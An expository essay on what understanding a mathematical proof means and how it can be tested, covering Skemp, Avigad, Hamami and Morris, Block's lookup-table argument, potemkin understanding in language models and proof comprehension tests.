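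Avigad says that even experts typically have an "aha moment" when they first see the Gaussian proof. But a student can recite it as easily as the algebraic one, and it is not quite as short as it looks, because most of the mathematical work went into the definitions it relies on. Readers benefit from the proof only if they can see or use its connections to those definitions.

### Reasons and abilities

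In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976) argued that teachers use the word "understanding" for two things. Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why. In one of his examples, children had been calculating areas, and a trainee teacher asked them for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. They answered 300 square centimetres, "because area is always in square centimetres".

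Skemp compares the two kinds of understanding with two ways of knowing a town. Someone who has learned fixed routes can get from the house to the office, but is lost after one wrong turn. A student who can only recite the √2 proof is in a similar position. Someone with a mental map can recover from a wrong turn and work out routes they have never walked.

He also gives the case for instrumental learning. It is often easier and produces right answers sooner, and even mathematicians who know the reasons use rules for speed. But learning rules first may make the reasons harder to learn. ASCD's *Teach Mathematics Right the First Time*, an article for teachers, describes a study by Pesek and Kirshner (2000) on area and perimeter. Students who learned the rules before the reasons gained no more conceptual understanding than students who were taught only the reasons, and probably gained less.

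"Knowing why" is harder to apply to proofs, because a proof already consists of reasons. The students in Schoenfeld's geometry class could memorise a reason for every line. Even a reader who sees why each step follows may not know why the proof includes it, and Skemp's distinction doesn't settle which of these someone has to know to understand the proof.

Avigad avoids this problem by listing abilities. A teacher who says that a student understands complex analysis will probably explain this by describing the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. In 2008 Avigad published a list of eleven such abilities for proofs, which Hamami and Morris reprint in *Understanding in mathematics* (2024). Someone who understands a proof may be able to fill in details for a sceptic, outline the argument, pick out its key step, explain why a step was to be expected, say where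 the proof uses each hypothesis, give examples, generalise it or relate it to a diagram.

In 2006 Avigad described understanding in terms of methods, meaning fallible procedures for reasoning. He later decided that this was too detailed, because understanding depends on certain abilities, whatever process produces them. One is the ability to recognise that a claim about whole numbers is a case of a general theorem in algebra. A student, a program or a whole community of mathematicians can therefore have such abilities. This view fits the way people talk about understanding, and it gives examiners something to test.

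But the list ends with "and so on", and two examiners could disagree about what belongs on it. Avigad accepts this, since ordinary talk about understanding is equally open-ended. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has a more basic objection to ability accounts of understanding. Philosophers largely agree that understanding *involves* abilities, but Sullivan argues that concluding it *is* a kind of know-how relies on an equivocation (using a word in two senses). Someone who understands why √2 is irrational can usually explain it, but this ability might be a result of the understanding rather than the understanding itself.

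### Recovering the plan

For Hamami and Morris, understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. The plan is a tree of intentions. A mathematician starts with the intention to prove the theorem and breaks it into smaller ones until each can be carried out in a single inference. A reader has to work out this tree and reproduce, by their own reasoning, the decisions behind it.

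The top of the tree for the √2 proof is the intention to show that no fraction equals √2. The four intentions below it are to assume that some fraction a/b in lowest terms equals √2, show that a is even, show that b is even, and infer a contradiction. The contradiction comes early in the plan but last in the text, which is one reason reading line by line can hide the plan.

The reader also has to see how someone could have thought of using lowest terms. They might have started with any fraction equal to √2 and discovered that its numerator and denominator are both even. Halving both gives an equal fraction, so the same argument shows that the new numbers are even too. The halving could then go on forever, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. Starting with a fraction in lowest terms avoids the endless halving.

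Hamami and Morris test their account on a proof that is easy to check but hard to understand, James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem of Cauchy's about groups. A group is, roughly, a set of elements that can be multiplied, in which every element has an inverse that multiplies with it to give 1. The theorem states that if a group has n elements and a prime p divides n, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of p.

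McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because the first p − 1 elements can be anything and the last must be the inverse of their product. Moving the first element of a list to the end gives a list whose product is also 1. If all the elements are equal, this changes nothing, and there is one such list for each solution of xᵖ = 1. Every other list belongs to a family of exactly p lists, each a rotation of the others. If there are r solutions and s families, then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides both sp and nᵖ⁻¹, it divides r.

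A reader can accept all this and still not know why anyone would count lists. McKay's introduction explains why, using the case p = 2. In the group's multiplication table, each row contains 1 exactly once. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so any 1s off the main diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. If the number of rows is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal must also be even, and these correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. The proof generalises the pairs to lists of p elements and the mirror image to rotation. Hamami and Morris point out that this answers exactly the questions a puzzled reader would ask, as we would expect if the reader had been missing the plan.

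On this account, the more of a proof's plan a reader has reconstructed, the better they understand the proof. The account also covers proofs found by luck or by a machine that didn't plan, because a reader can treat such a proof as if someone had planned it and construct a sensible plan for it. Later readers can therefore understand a proof better than its author did. Hamami and Morris mention proofs by Euler and Gauss that anticipated the methods of group theory. Later mathematicians could find plans for these proofs that weren't available to Euler and Gauss.

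The algebraic proof about sums of squares is a problem for them, though. Anyone fluent in algebra can reconstruct its plan: multiply out, look for two perfect squares, and supply the missing 2abcd. Yet the result remains mysterious. Perhaps the reader understands the proof completely but not why the *theorem* is true.

### Explanations and mental representations

Some philosophers would say that this reader lacks an explanation. Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it, and the two proofs about sums of squares illustrate the difference well. The irrationality of √2 also has a more explanatory proof. When we factor a square number into primes, every prime appears an even number of times. If a² = 2b², then 2 would appear an even number of times on the left and an odd number on the right, which is impossible because a whole number has only one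 prime factorisation. This proof shows that the contradiction comes from the extra 2. It also works for the square root of any whole number that isn't a square, since some prime appears in that number an odd number of times.

Mathematicians disagree about which proofs explain why a theorem is true. Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, has many proofs, and some experts prefer one that counts points on a grid while others prefer a more abstract algebraic one. It is also unclear what counts as grasping an explanation, since a student could memorize "there's an odd number of 2s on the right" from a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational and repeat it without understanding it.

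Cognitive scientists often say instead that understanding is having the right mental representations. A diagram helps with keeping track of positions and an algebraic expression helps with calculating, and someone with the right representation can do things that others can't. Skemp's map is a representation in this sense. This view explains why abilities tend to occur together, since a person can work out many routes from one map.

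But a representation is no use to someone who can't work with it. Brad, a student Alcock and Weber interviewed, had a good picture of an increasing function but could not turn it into a proof. Avigad's position is closer to the representational view than the word "ability" suggests. He wants to describe the internal organisation that produces behaviour, including how some abilities are built from others, but he thinks we can't separate representations from the processes that act on them.

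### Understanding theorems and concepts, and the feeling of understanding

Some of the disagreement arises because some people are asking about understanding a proof and others about understanding the theorem it proves. Understanding the proof that √2 is irrational means knowing how the argument works. Understanding the theorem means knowing what it claims and what follows from it, for example that the decimal expansion of √2 never ends or settles into a repeating pattern. A student may know all that without ever having seen a proof, while another may follow the proof and then write √2 = 1.4142, as if the decimal were exact.

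Understanding the *concept* of an irrational number goes beyond both. Avigad would describe it as another set of abilities, such as stating the definition, recognising examples and applying theorems about them. He notes that knowing a definition isn't enough, and for some concepts isn't even necessary, since a child can master counting numbers without the set-theoretic definition. Seeing more examples doesn't always help either, since someone who has met a hundred irrational numbers may understand them no better than someone who has met five and knows how they fit into the rest of arithmetic.

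A person's feeling of understanding may not match any of these. Skemp imagines a pupil who has just learned to multiply length by breadth. If told that he doesn't really understand area, the pupil would reply, "Of course I do. Look; I've got all these answers right." Carla, another of Alcock and Weber's students, called her correct and efficient proof "a bit flaky". Poincaré admitted that some people say they understand as soon as they are convinced that every step is correct, so two readers who are equally convinced may disagree about whether they understand the proof. A student's answer when an examiner asks "do you understand?" therefore depends partly on the student's own standard for understanding.

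### Hard cases

According to Hamami and Morris, a journal referee who has checked every line of a proof and done nothing else has verified the proof without understanding it. But the referee has at least one of the abilities on Avigad's list, answering a sceptic's challenges, and so by that standard partly understands the proof.

Few referees can work like this, and a proof checker such as Lean is a purer example of checking alone. Avigad points out that a fully formal version of a proof may be enormously long and that a single error ruins it. He argues that mathematicians become confident in a proof by understanding it. Hanna (1995), in *Challenges to the Importance of Proof*, found that practising mathematicians rank rigour below understanding and significance. They are more willing to accept a new theorem if it fits established results and its author has a good reputation.

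Mathematicians also use theorems without knowing their proofs. Anyone who calculates with numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers, relies on there being only one possible a and b for each number. This holds because √2 is irrational. If a + b√2 = c + d√2 with b and d different, then √2 would equal the fraction (a − c)/(d − b). Someone might use the irrationality of √2 this way for years without knowing how to prove it. By Avigad's standard, they can understand the theorem well without understanding its proof. He compares mathematics to modular software, in which programmers can use a component without knowing how it works, and such ignorance is often a sensible way to manage complexity.

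Hanna describes an extreme version, the zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a theorem is true and that the prover has a proof, without revealing anything about the proof. The verifier then has good grounds for believing the theorem but no understanding of the proof.

Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who died in 1920, is a harder case. He filled notebooks with formulas, mostly without proofs, and later mathematicians proved a great many of them. He clearly understood the subject. On an ability account, this is because he could keep finding new results, though he was weaker at justifying them and some of his claims were false. Hamami and Morris's account is about understanding proofs, so it doesn't cover a formula that came without one. Ramanujan probably had reasons he didn't write down, and someone who thinks understanding is grasping an explanation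 would want to know what they were.

Finally, suppose a program proves that √2 is irrational and applies the result correctly, but has no pictures of squares or diagonals. Avigad would ask what else it can do. Relating a proof to a diagram is only one of the eleven abilities he lists, and he sees nothing special about diagrams, since people's use of written symbols is just as complex. Someone who thinks the right representation of √2 is spatial would say the program lacks something important.

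Whether the program has a plan depends on how it works. In 2024 Hamami and Morris presumed that language models did not plan their proofs. That assumption is less safe now. Avigad notes that newer systems reason step by step and often do better if they first invent and solve easier versions of a problem.

### What each account means for testing

If understanding is a set of abilities, a test can measure it directly, as a driving test does by having the candidate drive. The main worry is whether the test is broad enough. Suppose an examiner draws 20 questions at random from a large family, and a student answers 18 correctly. By ordinary statistics, the student could probably answer between about 70% and 97% of the family. More questions would narrow the range, and questions of other kinds would cover other abilities. A separate question is whether perfect answers would be enough for understanding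 if they came from a giant table of stored replies.

If understanding is something that underlies the abilities, such as a plan the person has recovered or a mental map, answers are only evidence of it. More answers of the same kind may add very little, since a student who has only memorised the √2 proof can write it out twenty times. Skemp thought it was hard to infer a pupil's thinking from marks on paper, just as someone watching him walk across town could not tell whether he was following a fixed route or exploring. He thought talking with the pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out, though difficult in a class of more than thirty.

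The accounts also lead to different test questions. Hamami and Morris sort Avigad's eleven abilities into three groups. They assign five to recovering the plan, including outlining a proof and saying where it needs each hypothesis. They assign two to verification and four to general mathematical proficiency, which includes giving examples and drawing diagrams. An examiner who agreed with them would learn more from "Why does the √2 proof start with a fraction in lowest terms?" than from "Why is a even?" A student who could answer only the second question would have one of the abilities on Avigad's list but might still see the proof as a series of correct steps in an arbitrary order.

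## Whether answers alone can establish understanding

If understanding is a set of abilities, enough good answers ought to establish it. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no number of good answers would establish intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. His argument also applies to understanding a proof.

### A machine that looks up its answers

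Block imagines an hour's conversation by teletype, the setting of Alan Turing's test for machines. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, and the machine stores the list. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the examiner replies, the machine finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them, so it only ever compares and copies text.

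Such a machine could take an oral examination on the √2 proof. If the examiner asked why the proof starts with a fraction in lowest terms, the machine would type a good answer that a programmer had thought of beforehand. It would also have one for every possible follow-up. Block's argument can be applied to understanding as follows.

1. Suppose that understanding is nothing more than the capacity to answer sensibly, whatever the examiner asks.
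2. The lookup machine has this capacity, for an examination of any fixed length.
3. The lookup machine understands nothing.
4. So understanding is something more than this capacity.

Because the machine can answer whatever the examiner asks, a cleverer question would not expose it. A longer examination might, but the programmers could then prepare for that length. Block adds that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years.

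The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and compares it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until we learn his method, and then we credit the grandmasters. Similarly, the machine's good answers are really the programmers'. But Block also holds that a machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if the list had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers to credit. In his view, the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is too simple. He admits he can't say what richer processing would have to be like, and he allows for intelligent Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours.

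### How large the table would have to be

An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Suppose the examiner can ask any of k questions at each turn, and the right reply may depend on everything said before. The machine needs k stored replies for the first turn, k² for the second, and kⁿ for turn n, which add up to only slightly more than kⁿ when k is large. With 1,000 possible questions and 10 turns, that is about 10³⁰ replies. A computer writing a billion replies per second would need about 30 trillion years to write them all. Ten more turns would bring the total to about 10⁶⁰, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block estimates that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences.

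Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If someone claims that understanding is simply the capacity to answer well, one conceivable counterexample refutes the claim, however large the machine would have to be. This seems right. A defender could amend the claim to say that understanding is the capacity to answer well without an astronomically large table. But the amended claim makes understanding depend on how the answers are produced, which is what Block wanted to establish.

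Examiners, however, want to know whether good answers are evidence of understanding in real students and machines, none of which contains 10³⁰ replies. Suppose a machine has room for 10¹⁵ replies, and the examiner picks one of the 1,000 questions at random at each of ten turns. The chance that the table covers the whole conversation is about 10¹⁵/10³⁰, or one in a thousand trillion. In Bayes' rule, this is the probability of the answers given memory alone, so ten good answers would be overwhelming evidence that the machine was doing something other than looking them up.

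That calculation assumes each reply depends on the earlier ones. If the ten questions are unconnected, 1,000 stored replies cover every possible examination, and a well-read student might memorize a fair part of them. The calculation also assumes the examiner is unpredictable. If nearly everyone who asks about the √2 proof asks the same fifty questions, fifty replies will usually be enough.

The reply from size also rules out only stored answers. A table could record, for every whole number up to a million, whether its square root is irrational. But the root is rational only if the number is a perfect square, so a program could store just the 1,000 squares in that range and answer "irrational" for everything else. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also grow by 3, 5, 7 and so on, so a program of a few lines can generate them by adding odd numbers instead of storing them. That program is right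 about whole numbers of any size.

It's hard to say whether the short program has any understanding that the table lacked. Unlike the table, it uses a general fact about squares, but it could not explain what squares have to do with irrationality. Correct answers about a thousand different square roots would show that the program had a general method, but not whether it could follow the proof.

### Many rules fit the same answers

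Even when an examiner is sure that someone is following a general rule, the answers may not settle which rule it is. The numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 fit the rule n², but they also fit

n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

because the long product is zero whenever n is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. At n = 6 the first rule gives 36 and the second gives 156. An examiner who asks for a sixth number can tell these two apart, but other rules agree on six numbers and differ at the seventh, and so on without end.

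Ludwig Wittgenstein made this problem famous in his *Philosophical Investigations* with a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Saul Kripke's version, from 1982, uses an invented operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past sums fit both "plus" and "quus". Kripke's sceptic also argues that nothing in the person's mind settles which one they meant. An examiner doesn't have to take a side on that much stronger claim to have a problem, because finitely many correct answers always fit more than one rule.

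Some rival rules are less odd than quus. Suppose a student correctly says that √2, √3, √5 and √7 are irrational. The student may know that the square root of a whole number is irrational unless the number is a perfect square. But the same four answers also fit the mistaken belief that only primes have irrational square roots, or that every whole number except 1 does.

The same thing happens in tests for AI. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle whose grids are all three cells wide, with one grey cell in each row. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the row. Another researcher, Michael Hodel, had generalised the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The broader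 rule fits all the examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. When Beger and colleagues tested models' solutions to ARC puzzles on such broadened versions, accuracy fell to roughly 3%. It would be unfair to blame poor understanding for this, since the examples did not determine which rule was right.

### Keystones and potemkin understanding

Teachers don't worry that a pupil has learned quus instead of addition, because pupils don't make that mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation to explain why exams work for people but may not work for machines.

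Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f₀. People can misunderstand a concept only in a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations is much smaller than the set of all functions on X. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f₀ on all of them must be f₀, so a person who misunderstands the concept would get at least one wrong.

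The beliefs about square roots are a small example. Suppose for now that people only ever have the interpretations in the first three rows below.

| Interpretation | √4 | √6 | √9 | √14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational unless the number is a square (correct) | rational | irrational | rational | irrational |
| Only primes have irrational roots | rational | rational | rational | rational |
| Every root except √1 is irrational | irrational | irrational | irrational | irrational |
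| Irrational unless the last digit is 4 | rational | irrational | irrational | rational |

Then √4 and √6 together form a keystone. A student who thinks only primes have irrational roots gets √6 wrong, and one who thinks nearly every root is irrational gets √4 wrong, so the test needs both questions. But a machine that followed the rule in the last row would pass both and fail on √9 and √14. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. The system passes the keystone but has the concept wrong, and each string it gets wrong is a potemkin.

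Keystones are therefore a valid test for language models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people can. Without some such limit, a short test can't establish understanding. If a concept had just 30 yes-or-no questions, 2²⁸ interpretations (about 268 million) would pass a keystone of two questions, and only one of them would be correct.

### The experiment

To test whether models have potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues studied seven models prominent at the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone for each concept was its definition. Once a model had defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task, none of which was a proof: classifying examples, generating an example under given constraints,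 and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time when classifying, 40% when generating and 40% when editing. The classifying figure corresponds to a scaled error rate of 0.55, where 1 means no better than guessing, which gets half of those questions right. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

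This looks more like having no settled interpretation than having a wrong one. To investigate, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked them in a separate query to classify each one. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in under 2%. The framework's assumption that each system has one fixed interpretation therefore seems doubtful for a model like GPT-4o.

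The nearest mathematical evidence comes from two other papers. *CORE* (2025) examined exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors and found that the model could accurately describe the concept in most cases. For example, GPT-4o could restate the rational root theorem correctly but misapplied it. The theorem is that if a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a root p/q in lowest terms, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. It gives a very short proof that √2 is irrational, because the only possible rational roots of x² − 2 are ±1 and ±2, and none of their squares is 2. Because *CORE* selected exercises that GPT-4o had failed, it doesn't measure how common such failures were. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025) found a milder gap. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.5 at recognising mathematical definitions and 76.4 at filling in missing properties,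 and all the other models also did better at recognising definitions.

### Whether examinations work for people

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands it. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions and types of problem all the time and pass examinations without understanding much. The post offers no data, but Erica's correct proof about limits, which she could not explain, shows that this can happen with proofs too. Conversely, as the post points out, plenty of people can give examples of a concept they can't define.

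This objection is a bigger problem for the experiment than for the framework. If a rote learner can answer a question, then by definition that question alone is not a keystone, and the theory stands. But then a definition is probably not a keystone for many concepts, and a model that defines a concept and misuses it may be failing just as a rote learner does. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried larger keystones, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well, and found only modest improvement on further questions, which partly answers the objection. However, they didn't give the same tasks to a group of people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people who can recite a definition make them.

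Examinations test people's understanding to some extent, probably in part because people can't remember very much. Suppose an examiner chooses 5 proofs at random from 40 in the lecture notes. A student who has memorised 10 of the 40 has about one chance in 2,600 of having memorised all five. For most students, understanding some of the proofs is less work than memorising all 40. A language model that has memorised all 40 passes every time. So passing can be decent evidence that a student understands the material but nearly worthless as evidence that a model does.

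In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make a related point using measurement invariance, a concept from psychology. A test is invariant between two groups if members who have the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check this before they compare groups, but people who give human tests to language models usually don't. The paper compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where it may display a number that isn't a pulse. Its main examples are personality tests, where it's unclear that a model has the trait at all. Mathematics tests are less of a problem because the correct answers are the same for everybody, but how a correct answer relates to the answerer's other abilities may still differ between people and models.

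In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) compared eight models' answers to school mathematics questions with the records of 18,066 students. They used New York State's curriculum standards to identify each question's prerequisites. For 72.7% of the students' correct answers, the student had also answered every prerequisite question correctly. The figure for the best model, from the Qwen3 family, was only 48.2%, although it answered 92.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 79.6% for the students.

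The questions averaged about 16 prerequisites each. If errors fell at random, a model with 92.5% accuracy would get all 16 right about 29% of the time, and students with 79.6% accuracy would do so about 3% of the time. Compared with these rates, the model's errors were somewhat clustered and the students' errors were heavily clustered, as we would expect if human misunderstandings come in a few regular forms. But a perfect record is easier to achieve on fewer prerequisites, so some of the students' lead could come from having attempted fewer.

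### Newer models

Beger and colleagues adapted the potemkin tests to ARC puzzles and gave them to five newer models. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge five pairs of grids, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Three of the models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles. But the five models passed all the extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles, depending on the model. Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since a model that passes each of five independent tasks 80% of the time passes all five only 33% of the time.

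A better comparison with 2025 is how often a model went wrong after stating the rule correctly, which here meant writing a program that worked on the puzzle's own examples. Based on counts from Beger and colleagues, the five models then misjudged about 7% of the pairs and produced a faulty new pair about 16% of the time. On 50 puzzles made specially for the study, the figures were about 19% and 40%, though the models had written few correct programs there. The tasks differ from those of 2025, as do the concepts, of which there were 32 in 2025, so the numbers can't show exactly how much models have improved. But the gap between stating a rule and using it looks much smaller than in 2025 on familiar material, while it is still large on new material. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning also shrinks in the best and largest models.

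### Choosing questions and comparing mistakes

A table of stored answers can hold only so much, so examiners should ask questions that the answerer could not have foreseen, and let later questions depend on earlier answers. They should also vary the kind of question, because an answerer can follow a rule without understanding why it works. Asking for a thousand more square roots would never distinguish someone who understands the proof from a program that finds the roots by adding odd numbers, but asking for an explanation of a step might.

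Beger and colleagues tested whether five varied questions expose more failures than five of the same kind, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five extra tasks. One question of each kind exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for five questions of the same kind. The difference is small and not very reliable, and it nearly disappeared, at 15.0% against 14.4%, when the researchers left out the task of making up a new pair. Repeating the questions was also useful. Over ten rounds with fresh examples, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

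The source of the wrong examples mattered more. The false pairs that models accepted most often were generally real errors people made while attempting the puzzles. On the specially made puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the human errors, though the puzzles' designers had invented some of these. It accepted at most about 3% of any other kind of false pair, all of which the researchers had generated by program. Human errors often come from a rule that is close to the right one, so a solver has to know where the two rules differ to reject them. For square roots, a teacher could collect students' real mistakes and ask the next class, or a model, what is wrong with them.

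Mistakes are also informative if the questions are similar enough to compare. Someone who calls √9 irrational and √14 rational has made two errors that look unrelated. If the same person also calls √16 irrational and √24 rational, all four errors fit the rule that a root is irrational unless the number ends in 4. The examiner can test this explanation by asking about √25 and √34, which the rule also gets wrong. If the person's answers don't follow the rule, or change when the examiner repeats a question, the person was probably guessing or making slips.

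## Asking about the proof: comprehension tests and oral examination

A teacher can often learn more about a student's understanding by asking questions about a proof than by asking for the proof itself. The teacher might provide a written proof with questions about it, ask for a short summary, ask what is wrong with a faulty proof, or go through the argument with the student in person.

### Seven kinds of question

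*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven kinds of question, based on earlier research and interviews with mathematicians. Three are local, meaning a student can answer them by looking at one statement or a few neighbouring ones. The other four are holistic and require considering the whole proof.

The simplest local questions are about the meaning of terms and statements. For the √2 proof, an examiner could ask, "What does it mean for a fraction to be in lowest terms, and is 21/35 in lowest terms?" Someone who has only memorised the proof can also learn the definition in advance, and noticing that 7 divides both 21 and 35 is not much harder.

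Other local questions are about a statement's logical status, meaning its role in the argument. An example is "In step 1 we write a/b = √2. Do we know this, have we proved it, or are we supposing it?" We are supposing it, to show that it leads to a contradiction. A memoriser can prepare for this question too, because the answer is the same for every proof by contradiction.

The last kind of local question is about the justification of claims. "Why is a even if a² is even?" is a poor question for someone who has learned this version of the proof, since step 3 contains the answer. It is better to ask for a reason the text leaves out, such as why 4m² + 4m + 1 is one more than an even number. (4m² + 4m is twice 2m² + 2m.) But a memoriser who is good at school algebra would probably answer that too.

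The most familiar holistic question is a request for a summary: "Explain the idea of the proof in two sentences, without symbols." A good answer would be that if a fraction in lowest terms equalled the square root of two, its top would have to be even, which would make its bottom even too. But then it wouldn't be in lowest terms. Lecturers and textbooks often provide summaries like this, so a student can memorise one along with the proof.

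An examiner can also ask about the proof's modular structure, meaning how it divides into parts, with a question such as "Which part could you prove separately beforehand, and where does the proof use it?" The answer is the claim that a whole number with an even square is even, which the proof uses once for a and once for b. A memoriser might work this out from the words "for the reason given in step 3", or might have heard a lecturer point it out.

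Transfer questions ask students to apply the method to a new problem, such as proving that the cube root of 2 is irrational. The equation is now a³ = 2b³. An odd number has an odd cube, so a is even. Putting a = 2k gives 8k³ = 2b³, or b³ = 4k³, so b is even as well. A student could memorise this proof too, but not one for every root an examiner might choose. However, a student who is good at imitating proofs would probably succeed without preparing.

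Finally, students can be asked to illustrate the proof with an example. An examiner could say, "The fraction 99/70 is very close to √2. Go through the proof with a = 99 and b = 70 and say where it fails." It fails at step 2, because 99² is 9,801 and twice 70² is 9,800, so the proof's reason for a being even doesn't apply. This is the hardest of the seven to prepare for, since the proof contains no examples and the examiner can pick a new fraction every year.

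So a memoriser who knew what to expect could do well on at least five of the seven kinds. The mathematicians interviewed also mentioned two abilities that the research literature had not discussed: recognising where a proof stops being routine, and seeing why the obvious approach fails. For √2, the obvious approach is to try fractions one after another, which fails because there are infinitely many.

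### Building and checking the tests

Critics of university examinations have long complained that questions asking for proofs rely too much on recall. Davies (2019), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, traces the work on comprehension tests back to a 2000 paper by Conradie and Frith. These tests give students the written proof, so being able to recite it does not in itself help them.

In 2017 Mejía-Ramos and three colleagues published multiple-choice tests on three proofs from number theory and real analysis (the theory behind calculus). *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (2020) outlines how they built the tests. They wrote open-ended questions of all seven kinds, tried them on 12 students in interviews, and later gave multiple-choice versions to about 200 students. They then removed questions that were redundant or did not separate stronger students from weaker ones, cutting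 each test from 20 questions to 12.

Each of the three tests had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7, a common minimum for acceptable reliability. Alpha measures how far students who do well on some questions also do well on the others. If a test has k questions and the average correlation between pairs of questions is r, a standard version of the formula is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 12 questions, an average correlation between questions of only about 0.16 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. A test can therefore be acceptably reliable even if students' scores on one question are a poor guide to their scores on another. Alpha also doesn't show what a test measures. Twelve questions on the wording of a proof would probably have a high alpha too, because some students memorise more than others.

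A test that works in one place may also work badly in another. Students at an English university took one of the three tests, on a proof that the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't all be put in a list. They averaged 4.2 out of 12, when guessing would earn about 3, and alpha fell to 0.53. Scores on the seven questions most consistent with one another correlated at 0.55 with final course marks. This suggests that those questions measured something relevant to university mathematics, but course marks may partly reward recall.

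An experiment by Hodds, Alcock and Inglis provides better evidence. They trained students to explain the steps of a proof to themselves as they read. According to *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), the trained students explained a proof better than a control group and scored significantly higher on a comprehension test. The training didn't teach them the text of the proof, so the test must have measured something besides memory of the text. It could still have measured skill at answering the kind of question they had practised in training.

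Developing a test this way takes a lot of work, and every new proof needs a new test. *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* therefore offers lecturers a shorter procedure, in which they ask, for example, what type of proof is used and which lines use each hypothesis. A lecturer can also use the seven kinds as a checklist. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) describes multiple-choice questions written this way for a third-year analysis course. Students found them quite hard and averaged around 75%.

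### Summaries, and whether comprehension is one ability

The ability to summarise a proof is difficult to test with multiple-choice questions, because a student may recognise a good summary without being able to write one. Written summaries are also difficult to mark, since two good ones may have little in common. Davies asked students to summarise a proof in at most 40 words and had mathematicians compare the summaries two at a time. This method, called comparative judgement, relies on the observation that people are better at comparing two things, such as two weights, than at giving each a value on a scale.

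A statistical model turns the choices into scores. If two summaries have scores s and t, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers the one with score s:

P = eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the judges' choices.

Eleven judges, all doctoral students or recent graduates in mathematics, made 1,573 comparisons of 143 summaries of the proof about the numbers between 0 and 1, typically taking about 22 seconds per comparison. When the researchers split the judges into two groups at random, the two sets of scores had a typical correlation of 0.73, so the judges largely agreed about what made a summary good. They preferred summaries that mentioned the contradiction and the objects the proof constructs to reach it. They gave little credit for true but minor details, such as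 the fact that there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1.

The scores correlated only weakly with marks on the comprehension questions (0.28) and with course results (0.23). Students may have found the task unfamiliar, and 40 words is a small sample of a student's work. Summarising may also be a partly separate skill. Davies repeated the exercise with proofs about prime numbers and Fibonacci numbers, and concludes that the summaries reflect comprehension of the particular proof but not general mathematical performance.

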